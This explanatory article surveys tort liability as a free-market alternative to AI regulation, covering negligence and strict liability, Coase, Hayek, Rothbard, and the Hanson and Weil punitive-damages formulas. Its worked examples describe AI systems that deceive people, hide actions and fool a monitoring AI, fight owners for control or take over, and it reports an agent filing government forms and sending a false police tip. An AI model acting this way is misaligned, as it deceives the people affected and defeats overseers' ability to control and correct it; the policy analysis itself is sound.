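# Tort liability as a free-market alternative to AI regulation

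## Tort law, regulation and the free-market tradition

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for money. Since about 2023, some economists, lawyers and commentators, most of them in the United States, have proposed tort law as a way to govern the risks of artificial intelligence. Companies could build and sell systems without permission, and courts would make them pay for the harm those systems caused. Some writers who favour free markets like the idea because it requires no new agency or rulebook. Others distrust the courts as much as they distrust regulators, and expect open-ended lawsuits to hold back a young industry. The dispute draws on an older argument over pollution, property and the common law, the body of rules that judges build up by deciding cases.

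The usual alternative to liability is ex ante regulation, which means rules or approvals that apply before any harm occurs. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes two versions of it for the most capable ("frontier") AI systems. An agency could set safety standards and check that companies meet them, or it could require companies to get a license before they develop or release a risky system. Tort liability is ex post, which means the duty to pay arises only after someone gets hurt, although a company that expects to pay later has a reason to be careful now.

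### How a tort suit works

The person who claims an injury (the plaintiff) sues the person or company they say is responsible (the defendant). If the plaintiff wins, the court usually orders the defendant to pay damages, though it can also order the defendant to stop (an injunction), according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law*.

In an ordinary accident case, the plaintiff must prove duty, breach, causation and damages. People and companies owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk. A driver who texts at the wheel and hits a cyclist has breached that duty. The texting must also have caused the crash, so the claim fails if the cyclist ran a red light and even an attentive driver would have hit him. Finally, the cyclist must have suffered a loss, such as hospital bills or missed wages. A driver who texts for an hour without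 hitting anyone may owe the state a fine but is not liable in tort.

Under negligence, a party is liable only for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts tend to interpret breach of this duty narrowly. After an SUV crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed so large a vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts treat the violation of a safety statute or of an industry's own customs as strong evidence of negligence, but a company that has obeyed every regulation can usually still lose a negligence case.

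Under strict liability, the plaintiff must prove causation and loss but not a breach of duty. If rubble from a dynamite blast hits a passer-by, or a pet tiger bites a neighbour, the blaster or the tiger's owner has to pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which they identify by considering how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, how valuable the activity is and how common it is. Driving kills far more people than tigers do, but negligence governs car crashes, partly because almost everyone drives.

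Product liability covers harm from defective goods, such as a kettle whose handle snaps and scalds the person pouring. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture that varies from state to state, although lawyers often call it strict. If one kettle left the factory with a cracked handle, the maker generally can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. If the complaint is that the design was poor, many courts apply a test much closer to negligence.

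Most awards consist of compensatory damages, which aim to put the plaintiff, as far as money can, in the position he or she would have been in without the injury. Courts can add punitive damages to punish or deter. A driver who hit the cyclist through inattention would normally owe only compensatory damages, but could also owe punitive damages if the collision was deliberate.

### Why a duty to pay changes behaviour

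When an activity imposes a cost on people outside the transaction, economists call that cost an externality. Factory smoke is the textbook case, because the soot falls on neighbours who have no part in the sale between the factory and its customers.

Suppose a quarry company blasts near a row of houses. Each year there is a 1-in-10 chance that flying rock does $1 million of damage, an expected loss of $100,000. Heavy mats that hold the rock down cost $60,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 in 50, which reduces the expected loss to $20,000. If the company never pays for damage, it has no financial reason to buy the mats. If it pays for all damage, it has "internalised" the externality, and it buys the mats because they cost $60,000 and save it $80,000. It will not buy a further device that costs $30,000 and prevents the last $20,000 of expected damage. On the economic view that is also the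 right decision, because the device costs more than the harm it prevents.

A negligence rule would probably also lead the company to buy the mats, since a court could find it careless to blast without them. But the two rules can lead to different decisions about whether to blast at all. Suppose blasting saves the company $70,000 a year compared with cutting the stone by machine, before counting mats and damage. Under strict liability, the company would pay $60,000 for mats and an expected $20,000 in damages, so it would switch to machines. Under negligence, a company that uses mats has taken reasonable care and owes nothing for the remaining accidents. It would spend only the $60,000 and keep blasting, and the neighbours would bear the expected $20,000 in losses. Weil relies on this difference. For AI, the most important decision may be whether to train or release a poorly understood system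 at all, and a court applying negligence is unlikely to examine that decision.

The arithmetic works only if victims can prove who hurt them, courts award roughly the right damages, and the company can pay. A "judgment-proof" defendant has too little in assets and insurance to pay.

### Customers and bystanders

The people living beside the quarry never agreed to anything, but a customer can ask for a warranty, accept a lower price for a riskier product or buy elsewhere. Someone who takes freedom of contract seriously therefore has a reason to leave many customer injuries to the terms of sale and keep tort law mainly for injuries to strangers.

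The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard defended a strong version of this view in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982). He argued that the buyer of a faulty watch should be able to sue only the shop that sold it, since the buyer made no contract with the manufacturer. He also argued that a long-time smoker who gets lung cancer has accepted the risk and has no claim against the cigarette company. American courts have moved well away from both positions. The general duty of care does not depend on a contract, although van der Merwe and colleagues note that a contract can limit it in certain cases.

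Only some victims of AI harms can bargain over the risk in advance. A firm that licenses a chatbot for its help desk can negotiate over who pays when the chatbot gives a customer wrong information. Someone whose bank login is stolen by a criminal using an AI model has no such chance, and may never find out that AI was involved. When the victim could not bargain, the choice is between tort law, regulation and leaving the loss on the victim. A believer in free contract has the least reason to object to liability for these harms.

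### Hayek and Coase

Free-market support for judge-made law has several sources, which disagree with each other. *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), is about central planning and does not discuss courts. Hayek argues that much of the knowledge an economy depends on concerns particular times and places, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine. Nobody can gather it all in one office, because statistics leave out the details that matter. Prices solve this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users all over the world economise on it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal.

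The argument extends to liability by treating expected damages as something like a price on causing harm. The engineers who know a system best then work out how to reduce the harm, and no official has to tell them how. Weil argues that AI developers understand the capabilities and weaknesses of their systems far better than regulators do, and that making them pay for harm gives them a reason to use what they know. This argument suits strict liability better than negligence. A negligence court needs much of the technical knowledge that a regulator lacks, because it has to decide which precautions were reasonable, while a strict-liability court has to settle only who caused the harm and how much it cost. Hayek conceded one point that helps the case for regulation, which is that well-chosen experts might be best placed to command scientific knowledge, but he added that this merely moves the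 difficulty to choosing the experts.

Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) gives less support to tort liability than his free-market reputation suggests. Economists of the time, following Arthur Pigou, wanted to make a smoky factory liable for the harm it caused, tax it or move it away from homes. Coase thought these remedies often gave bad results because harm is reciprocal. Protecting the neighbours hurts the factory, so he thought the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm.

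His main example is a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land. One steer destroys 1 ton of crops a year, two destroy 3 tons, three destroy 6 and four destroy 10, and a ton sells for $1. If the rancher is liable, a third steer adds $3 in damages, so he adds it only if the meat sells for more than that plus his other costs. (With four steers he would owe $10 a year, so he would rather pay $9 a year for a fence.) If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to go from three steers back to two, so keeping the third still costs him $3 in forgone payment. The herd ends up the same size under either rule, but the direction of payment changes.

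That result holds only when bargaining costs nothing, an assumption Coase called very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up terms and check that everyone keeps to them. When this is expensive, the court's initial rule may remain in place, and judges directly affect what gets produced. Coase believed that economists overrated government regulation, but he said this belief does not show how much regulation there should be. He thought regulation was most likely to help where a harm affects a large number of people. A widely used AI system has millions of possible victims, who cannot bargain with its developer beforehand. On Coase's reasoning, the liability rule then matters a great deal, but regulation is at least worth considering.

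### Epstein and Rothbard

In 1973 the law professor Richard Epstein set out a theory of strict liability based on causation rather than costs. As Rothbard reports it, the theory rests on plain statements such as "A hit B" or "A compelled B to hit C". In the 1896 American case *Courvoisier v. Raymond*, a storekeeper facing a riot shot a plainclothes policeman who had come to help him. The jury found for the policeman, but the appeals court reversed because a reasonable man might have made the same mistake. Epstein instead starts from the fact that the storekeeper shot the policeman, and for him the only hard question is whether the policeman had threatened the storekeeper first. The theory appeals to free-market readers partly because it gives judges less room to decide cases by their own ideas of social policy.

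Epstein found support for his theory of strict liability in the older common law, and *Richard Epstein, strict liability, and the history of torts* concludes that later research has not overturned his historical claims. Other scholars attacked the theory's account of causation. Epstein replies in *Toward a General Theory of Tort Law* that a rigorous account of causation is logically possible and workable in practice.

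Epstein (1982) nevertheless argues in *The Principles of Environmental Protection* that damages suits are not enough, using driving as an example. A ban on all driving would prevent every accident but take away everyone's liberty to drive. Relying on damages alone leaves people under-protected, because money cannot undo a death, and the injustice is worse if the driver is insolvent. Individual citizens also cannot go to court to keep every dangerous driver off the road. Epstein therefore considers driving licences a proper complement to private suits, with the right mix depending on which errors each remedy produces.

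Rothbard, writing in the same issue, rejected every rule made in advance. He argued that building codes and inspections punish the innocent, since a builder whose building stands has wronged nobody. He added that a builder whose building collapses after passing inspection often escapes liability because he followed the rules. Rothbard also rejected Coase's reasoning, because he thought costs were subjective and could not be added up into a "social cost" for courts to minimise. Both men discuss an English case in which a doctor built a consulting room against a confectioner's kitchen and sued over the vibration from the machinery. Coase argued that who won would not affect production, provided the neighbours could bargain cheaply. Rothbard thought the confectioner should have won because he was there first and had earned a right to make the noise.

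Rothbard paired strict liability with demanding standards of proof. He treated visible smoke as an invasion of property in itself, unless the polluter was there first, but he required victims of invisible gases or radiation to prove actual harm. They would have to trace that harm to the particular defendant beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard used in criminal trials, and statistical correlation would not be enough. He also held that employers are not liable for torts they did not direct, which, taken literally, would shield most AI companies from liability for their employees' mistakes. Rothbard accepted that plaintiffs in air pollution cases would generally achieve very little, and an article on the economics site Econlib argues that these hurdles in practice cancel out his strict position on pollution.

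### Charging for harm that did not happen

The AI liability proposals conflict with this part of the tradition. Weil imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into taking part because it has too few volunteers. Some suffer severe side effects and sue. Compensatory damages would cover their injuries. Weil would add punitive damages for the much larger disaster that a similar failure could have caused, so the company would pay in part for deaths that never occurred. Weil's reason is that nobody could collect after a catastrophe that bankrupted the company or destroyed the courts.

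Rothbard's principles leave little room for that. Only a victim may sue, so the patients have a claim for what happened to them, if they can prove it, but the people who might have died in a worse case have none. Rothbard also denied that anyone could measure risk to society as a whole. He accepted punishment and wanted to move criminal penalties into tort law. He thought a failed attempt at murder could usually count as a tort, but only because it typically involves an assault on a real person or puts that person in fear. Strangers who come through a near miss without knowing of it have been neither assaulted nor put in fear.

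The economic argument is more open to liability for risks that happened not to cause harm. If the aim is to make companies bear the expected cost of what they do, the outcome of a particular risk should not matter much. But the court then has to estimate the probability and size of an event that nobody has observed. Weil accepts this and asks technical researchers to develop methods for making the estimate. Someone who favors liability for Hayek's reasons may question how much this differs from asking a regulator to make it.

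## Strict liability with punitive damages: the proposals of Hanson and Weil

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed a way to charge for near misses that would require courts to estimate much less. His blog post *Foom Liability*, which Weil later cited, addresses a disaster scenario that begins when someone sets an AI system to improve itself. The system finds an improvement so large and so widely useful that its abilities grow by many orders of magnitude in a short time. ("Foom" is a nickname for this sudden growth.) It also becomes an agent with wide-ranging aims, and those aims change radically. Its owners notice nothing, or do nothing, until it can hide its plans or fight them off, and it then kills everyone.

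Hanson was less worried about this than some other writers, but he did not want policy to depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, including his own. He wanted a rule that would cost little if the risk is low and help a great deal if it is high. His proposal assumes that, because the scenario has so many steps, there should be many near misses for every full disaster. A system might try to hide its plans and get caught, try to escape control and fail, or manage both but lack the abilities to do existential damage. If companies expect to pay for near misses, and to pay more the closer the miss, their efforts to avoid them should also make the full disaster less likely. The scheme fails if dangerous systems give no such warnings.

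He chose strict liability because nobody yet knows what proper care would look like here. Companies at substantial risk of a large judgment would have to carry insurance, to prove beforehand that they could pay. The damages would follow a formula:

D = (M + H) × F^N

D is what the company owes and H is the harm the victims suffered. M (a sum of money greater than zero) and F (a number greater than 1) are for policymakers to set. N counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

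- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values had changed greatly
- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

Suppose M is $1 million, H is $10 million and F is 2. If none of the conditions contributed, the company owes $11 million. Each condition that did contribute doubles the bill. A modest change in F makes an enormous difference at the top of the scale:

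| Conditions that contributed (N) | Damages if F = 2 | Damages if F = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 3 | $88 million | $704 million |
| 8 | $2.816 billion | about $721 billion |

M matters most when a system does something alarming but causes little harm. If F were 2, the harm were only $10,000 and all eight conditions contributed, the company would owe about $259 million, compared with $2.56 million without M.

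Hanson did not suggest values for M and F. He hoped that people who agreed on the general policy could argue only about those two numbers. He reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known believers in this kind of disaster, could see the scheme "actually helping" if governments enforced it worldwide. In June 2024 Hanson added that victims should collect only part of these enlarged awards, with the rest going to a much more diffuse recipient, presumably because someone who stands to gain millions from a small injury has little reason to avoid it.

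It is less clear that the rule would cost little if the risk is low. Some of the eight conditions, such as fighting the owners for control, would rarely be met, but two, agency and breadth, now describe ordinary products. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are deploying AI agents, and many agents can do a wide range of tasks. If one orders the wrong stock and costs a supplier $5,000, and both conditions contributed to the mistake, the formula with M = $1 million and F = 2 gives damages of about $4 million. Hanson limited the policy to "certain AI-mediated harms" without saying which, and its cost in the low-risk case depends heavily on which harms it covers.

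### Weil's design

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) proposes a larger reform. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an AXRP podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he illustrates how this distorts a company's decisions. Suppose releasing a system has a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The company's expected gain is $50 billion. Filan mentions that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that figure, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-million chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 billion. The company therefore expects to profit from the release even though, unless customers also gain a lot, everyone else can expect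 to lose from it.

Weil's remedy combines strict liability, punitive damages and compulsory insurance. He wants courts or legislatures to impose strict liability by treating the training and deployment of advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Weil thinks developers would escape liability too often under negligence law. If OpenAI did all the standard testing before releasing a model, and a criminal then got around the safeguards and used it to run a huge internet scam, OpenAI would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

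Often one company trains a model, another adapts it to a task and a third sells it. Weil would have the court apply strict liability to those that did something abnormally dangerous and negligence to the others. In most states a victim could collect the full award from any one of the liable companies, which could then demand contributions from the rest.

Under the insurance rule, a company would need liability cover before deploying a potentially dangerous system, and the required amount would grow with the system's dangerous capabilities. The company could not deploy the system if no insurer would sell it an affordable policy and its investors would not put up enough capital instead. Weil wants this rule partly because some developers think the risk is imaginary and would ignore the threat of a lawsuit. He mentions Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not really believe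 in extinction risk. An insurer that would have to pay the claims is likely to be more cautious.

Weil admits that compulsory insurance is something of a hybrid between liability and ex ante regulation. A government official has to decide how much harm each system could do, and a company without enough cover has to wait to deploy. He still prefers it to licensing, because the official sets only the amount of cover, and the company and its insurer then decide whether deploying the system is worth the premium.

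### Why damages should exceed the harm

Hanson and Weil both draw on an established argument for punitive damages. Its standard statement is A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell's 1998 article *Punitive Damages: An Economic Analysis*. They argue that total damages should equal the harm divided by the probability that the injurer has to pay for it.

Say a factory's waste does $100,000 of damage, but victims can trace it to the factory only one time in four. If the factory pays $100,000 when they do, its expected bill is $25,000, so it will not buy a $40,000 filter that would prevent the damage. Under the Polinsky and Shavell rule, it pays $400,000 when victims trace the waste, of which $300,000 is punitive. Its expected bill is then $100,000, so it buys the filter. If victims could trace the waste only one time in a hundred, the award would have to be $10 million.

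The rule divides by the probability that a court will collect damages. After extinction that probability is zero, so the rule gives no usable figure. Weil therefore applies punitive damages to near misses, which leave a surviving victim and a defendant able to pay.

### The clinical trial in figures

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) assigns numbers to the drug trial in which an AI system manipulates people into taking part. In this version, the system also hides what it is doing from the staff and fools a simpler, more trusted AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million.

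The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 1 in 500 chance of an uninsurable catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The punitive award is therefore one five-hundredth of $1 trillion, or $2 billion. Each participant receives $20 million of it, on top of $100,000 in compensation. The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that current doctrine is an obstacle, because it requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages and courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples.

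A company that expected to pay on this scale would have reason to slow down. If waiting six months for better safety tools cost it $500 million and halved the chance of catastrophe to 0.1%, the delay would cut the expected harm by $1 billion, so waiting would be worthwhile. Without the punitive damages, the same delay would save the company only part of the $10 million.

### Weil's formula

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general version. The punitive damages S for one plaintiff are:

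S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the total expected harm from uninsurable catastrophes, which was $2 billion in the drug trial. This is different from Hanson's N. CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the company's conduct. In the drug trial, CP / CT is $100,000 divided by $10 million, or 1/100, which gives each participant $20 million.

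The last fraction measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity. It is 1 if precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the uninsurable risk, and 0.2 if they reduce that risk by only 10%. EA is the average elasticity over all compensable harms. When every injury is of the same kind, as in the drug trial, EP equals EA and the fraction has no effect.

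Suppose instead that the system tricked only 50 of the patients into joining, and the other 50 joined willingly but got the wrong dose because of a data-entry error. Each patient still loses $100,000. Preventing the deception would do a lot to reduce the larger risk, so its elasticity is 1, while preventing data-entry errors would do little, so their elasticity is 0.2. The average elasticity across the patients is 0.6. Each tricked patient then receives about $33.3 million in punitive damages, and each wrongly dosed patient receives about $6.7 million. Total punitive damages are still $2 billion.

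This arrangement is meant to discourage companies from preventing only the visible accidents. If the company had fixed the data-entry errors in advance, it would have saved $5 million in compensation but still owed the whole $2 billion in punitive damages, all of it to the 50 tricked patients. To reduce the punitive damages, it has to reduce N, the risk of catastrophe. Weil notes, however, that if a company eliminates every compensable injury but leaves the large risk in place, nobody can sue and it pays nothing.

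The incentive also depends on how a court measures CT. Suppose the drug-trial system had only a 1-in-10 chance of hurting any patients. If the court uses the actual harm, $10 million, the company pays $2 billion in punitive damages when patients are hurt. Its expected payment at release is therefore $200 million, for a risk worth $2 billion. If the court instead uses the harm the company could have expected at release, CT is only $1 million. Each plaintiff then gets $200 million, the total is $20 billion, and the expected payment is the correct $2 billion. This again applies the Polinsky and Shavell rule, with the award divided by the chance of a near miss.

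Weil defines CT as expected harm, but he also says that estimating it amounts to finding how much compensable harm the system has done, because the company will presumably withdraw the system once it has misbehaved. His $2 billion figure uses that shortcut. It gives the right incentive only if a near miss was almost certain to come before a disaster. Otherwise the awards need to be larger, perhaps too large for the company to pay.

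### Putting a number on the risk

N is the hardest quantity to estimate. Weil suggests using model evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and tends to do. For each route to a catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system is capable of following it, and another the chance that it would do so if it could. If those chances were 5% and 4%, their product would be 0.2%, the figure in the drug-trial example. Adding up the expected harm from the routes evaluators identify gives a minimum, since they will have missed some. Weil would also have them look for broader signs of danger, such as seeking power or resisting shutdown.

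The jury has to judge the risk as a reasonable person would have judged it when the company trained or deployed the system. Weil says evaluators can use the near miss to choose which routes to study, but should not raise their probabilities because of it, since the company could not have known it was coming. This is in tension with one of his arguments against regulation, that a jury knows more than a regulator did because it has seen how the system failed. On AXRP, he partly reconciles the two by saying that the way a system fails can show what its makers should have known, but that a jury shouldn't make too much of it. If so, juries have some advantage over regulators, though a smaller one than he implies when arguing against regulation.

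Weil is not very worried about mistakes by individual juries. Juries already put figures on pain and suffering after hearing rival experts, and he expects them to do the same here. A company decides on its precautions before it knows which jury it will face, so it responds to the average award it expects. Even if some juries are too harsh and others too lenient, companies would still take roughly the right precautions, as long as awards aren't consistently too high or too low.

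### The case for a free-market reader

Several of Weil's arguments should appeal to people who distrust regulation. One is that a society can adopt liability without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Weil describes a debate in which some researchers want draconian restrictions, while others fear that any obstacle to innovation will be costly and will weaken the United States against China. Under liability, a company that thinks its system is safe can release it, but must pay for the harm if it is wrong. If the optimists are right, companies will have little harm to pay for.

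Strict liability works well for compensatory damages, where the court only has to assess harm that has happened. It works less well for punitive damages, because the jury has to estimate a probability that people disagree about. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk involves such an estimate, even if nobody states it, and that regulators need more knowledge than juries do, because they have to judge how large the risk is and also decide what companies should do about it.

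Weil doubts that regulators can identify the right precautions, since even the AI companies do not know how to make very capable systems reliably safe. A regulator, who knows less than the companies, will require some precautions that cost more than they are worth and overlook others that would have helped. Filan suggests that the case for regulation is strongest if the companies don't know what they are doing but someone in government does. Weil says he doesn't think Congress "knows better" than OpenAI's staff.

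Strict liability also makes safety research profitable. Regulation and negligence standards can force a company to adopt existing precautions, but a company that has adopted them all gains little by inventing a better one. Suppose a developer has taken every standard precaution and still expects its systems to do $100 million of harm. It would owe nothing for that harm under negligence but all of it under strict liability, which would therefore lead it to spend up to $50 million on research that cuts the harm in half. Weil concedes that companies would still do too little of this research because rivals can use the results without paying, so he would add prizes or other subsidies.

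The most obvious free-market objection is that heavy liability will slow innovation. Weil replies that it will do so only when a system's risks rival its benefits, which is when society should want developers to hesitate. If a system is worth more than the harm it might do, its customers should be willing to pay a price that covers the expected damages. But some benefits of AI go to people who pay nothing for them, so a company might abandon a project that is good for society as a whole. Weil recommends grants, tax credits and prizes for those cases. He regards excusing companies from damages as a subsidy too, and a badly targeted one, because the most harmful projects gain the most from it. Someone who dislikes subsidies in general may accept that criticism without supporting the grants.

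Weil, who used to advocate a carbon tax, thinks liability suits AI better than a tax because AI differs from carbon in two ways. The victim of an AI harm can often identify the system that caused it, whereas nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular car. AI risk is also harder to tax. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but AI risk has no such unit, and a tax on the size of a model would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one.

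In 2024, Weil applied these arguments to Anthropic, which had written to California legislators opposing SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most capable AI models, as then drafted. Anthropic asked for deterrence rather than enforcement before any harm. Weil broadly agreed with that aim but thought the company's proposal would not achieve it, because developers would be liable only after an actual catastrophe, and only if they had fallen short of best practices. He pointed out that best practices may not be good enough in a field whose main problems remain unsolved, and that liability after the fact cannot address human extinction, a danger Anthropic's chief executive had publicly recognised. He concluded that a company with Anthropic's beliefs should support punitive damages for near misses. His argument depends on a belief in extreme risk that many free-market opponents of regulation do not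 share.

### Legislation rather than judge-made law

Much of the free-market tradition prefers judge-made law, but Weil says he is not arguing that courts should create the liability rules he proposes. Courts can only rule on harms that have already happened, and AI might change a great deal before the first important case is over. With a statute, companies could know in advance that strict liability and punitive damages will apply.

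According to Weil, parts of the plan require legislation, including compulsory insurance and a rule that would send part of each punitive award to a fund for AI safety. He believes state courts could change the punitive damages rules on their own authority. He also wants a broad view of which AI harms a company should have foreseen, and larger awards for deaths, because tort damages leave out what a life was worth to the person who lost it.

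Weil also does not want to abolish regulation. He does not object to some specific safety rules, provided the statute says they do not displace tort claims. He also accepts that liability cannot cover certain harms. For example, Meta might publish a model that helps a Chinese company catch up, and OpenAI might respond by rushing out a dangerous product. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of openly published models may be justified. He calls liability the centrepiece of AI governance, with other policies to fill the gaps.

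### How the two designs differ

The drug trial shows how much the results of the two formulas can differ. The system acted as an agent and deceived people, and a jury might well find that its owner monitored it negligently, which would meet three of Hanson's conditions. With $10 million of harm, M at $1 million and F at 2, the company would then owe $88 million under Hanson's formula. Weil's method gives $2.01 billion, including compensation. Hanson's formula would need an F of about 5.7 to reach that figure.

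If the trial had injured 200 people instead of 100, Hanson's award would almost double, to $168 million. Weil's would rise by only $10 million, to $2.02 billion, because his punitive damages depend on the catastrophe that might have happened. Hanson's formula contains no estimate of that catastrophe, so the legislators who chose M and F would have to allow for it in advance, without knowing anything about the system.

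Weil told Filan that Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil doubts it would limit that discretion much, because several of the conditions are matters of degree and a court would still have to decide how to treat a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also finds the formula fairly arbitrary and sees no good reason to give all eight conditions the same weight. A company that hides its system's behaviour from customers could face the same multiplier as one whose system fights its owners for control.

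Hanson's version still has an advantage for businesses, because a company and its insurer could work out most of a bill from the statute, whereas under Weil's they would have to guess what a jury will think of the experts. Filan proposed as a compromise that researchers design a simple checklist that approximates Weil's formula. Weil said this would be really valuable and that a legislature could make it binding, though he doubted that judges would do so on their own. He did not think the technical knowledge needed to design it existed yet.

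Both designs have trouble with near misses. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, describes two incidents involving an internal research agent at Anthropic. The agent tried to fill in visa applications on US State Department forms, and it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The applications were incomplete and had no effect, and the tip was marked as spam. With no compensable loss, CP in Weil's formula is zero, and so are the punitive damages. Hanson's M would penalize conduct like this, but somebody would still have to bring a claim, and tort law normally requires a loss.

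### The intended readers

Hanson offered his plan as a compromise between people who disagree about the risk of foom. He argued that it would promote total welfare under a wide range of assumptions, and did not appeal to liberty, property rights or the common law. Neither he nor Weil first presented his plan as a free-market alternative to regulation.

Weil has written for several audiences. His "centerpiece" article is a reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who want to rely mainly on administrative regulation. In the article with the formula, he addresses AI safety researchers and asks them to help estimate its terms. An AI law association co-sponsored a talk he gave, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), which he co-wrote, presents much the same reforms to the insurance industry as a source of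 new business, and suggests easier rules for technologies that prove safer, such as future self-driving cars.

Weil comes closest to addressing opponents of regulation in *The case for AI liability* (2025), a reply to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, partly because he feared that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and hurt small developers. Weil warns that the moratorium would replace emerging forms of accountability with a regulatory vacuum. The economic reasoning that made his plan easy to restate in free-market terms, about externalities and incentives, came from his earlier work. Legislators in Rhode Island later took up a bill on AI liability.

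By October 2026 liability had supporters in the Trump administration. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, favoured making developers financially responsible for the safety of their products, and argued that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Hanson and Weil had proposed much larger changes, since existing law has no special charge for near misses and no general rule of strict liability for AI. On October 30 Weil (2026) argued in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* for changing the law to make AI companies responsible for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

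## The view that existing common law is enough

Weil wants legislatures to change tort law for AI. Many free-market writers prefer courts to regulators but see no need for that change. They think judges already have the rules they need, and that a company whose AI system hurts someone should be liable as it would be if it had used a van or a spreadsheet. This position requires almost nothing from Congress, which is part of its appeal, but it depends on present law giving acceptable results when an AI system does harm.

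### Thierer's list of remedies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in an April 2023 study that courts could already deal with the risks of AI. That November, while senators were discussing whether AI companies should need a licence, the libertarian magazine Reason relayed his argument in *Did Chuck Schumer Just Come Out Against Top-Down AI Licensing?*

Thierer listed product liability, negligence, design defects law, failure to warn (when a seller doesn't disclose a danger), breach of warranty (when a product doesn't do what the seller promised), property law, contract law and "other torts". He wants the law to treat a new algorithm as innocent until proven guilty and to respond to evidence of actual harm. He expects the common law to adapt to new technology, and companies to make their products safer to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity.

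Reason also cites an example from a 2019 Brookings report by the legal scholar John Villasenor. Some AI systems keep learning after they are sold, and what they learn may make them dangerous. Villasenor thought courts could hold the maker liable if it was reasonably foreseeable that the system would receive bad data, and if customers were using it in a foreseeable way. This applies an existing rule to a new kind of product, but victims have a claim only for harm the maker could have foreseen.

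Reason admits that the American tort system is "notoriously costly and inefficient" but considers it better than licensing, and supports this by comparing the cost of the tort system with the cost of federal regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform put the costs and compensation in the tort system at $443 billion in 2020, or 2.1% of GDP. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, estimated in 2022 that federal regulations cost $1.927 trillion, or 8% of GDP.

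These totals measure different things. The quarry company from the earlier example can spend $60,000 on mats and still expect to do $20,000 of damage a year. If a regulator orders it to buy the mats, the $60,000 counts as a cost of regulation. If it buys the same mats for fear of lawsuits, the tort total leaves out the $60,000 and includes the $20,000 in damages and any legal costs. Tort law then looks much cheaper, although the company has taken the same precaution. The $20,000 in damages is also not a cost to society in the way the mats are, because the money goes from the company to the neighbours it injured.

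The regulatory total covers all federal rules, most of which don't concern new technology, and neither total subtracts the cost of the injuries that lawsuits or regulations prevent. Comparing the totals therefore can't show whether licensing AI would cost more than suing over it.

### Dickinson's defence of doing less

Legal scholar Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes his article *Law Proofing the Future* as "a defense of doing less". He argues that the future needs protection from the law, contrary to the advice lawmakers often hear that they must "future proof" the law against AI.

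Dickinson begins by tracing a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. Novels, comic books, film, radio, cable television and video games all went through something similar, and he explains the pattern partly with the sociologist Stanley Cohen's theory of moral panic. Members of Congress proposed more than 150 bills about AI in the 2023–24 session. Dickinson accepts that new legislation is sometimes sensible, but thinks people usually want more of it than the reasons justify.

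Dickinson draws on Hayek's argument about local knowledge to claim that lawmakers who act on this urge know too little to act well. Dickinson says the problem is worse in a field that changes as fast as AI. Regulators have to guess where the technology is going, and they write rules before anyone has settled the questions.

The companies that know more then help to write the rules. Dickinson cites the economist George Stigler, who concluded in 1971 that industries generally obtain regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The political economist Mancur Olson explained why the public rarely stops them. If a rule costs 100 million people $1 each and is worth $50 million to one company, that company will send lobbyists to Washington and hardly anyone else will bother. Dickinson expects firms such as Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them, and their smaller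 rivals to suffer.

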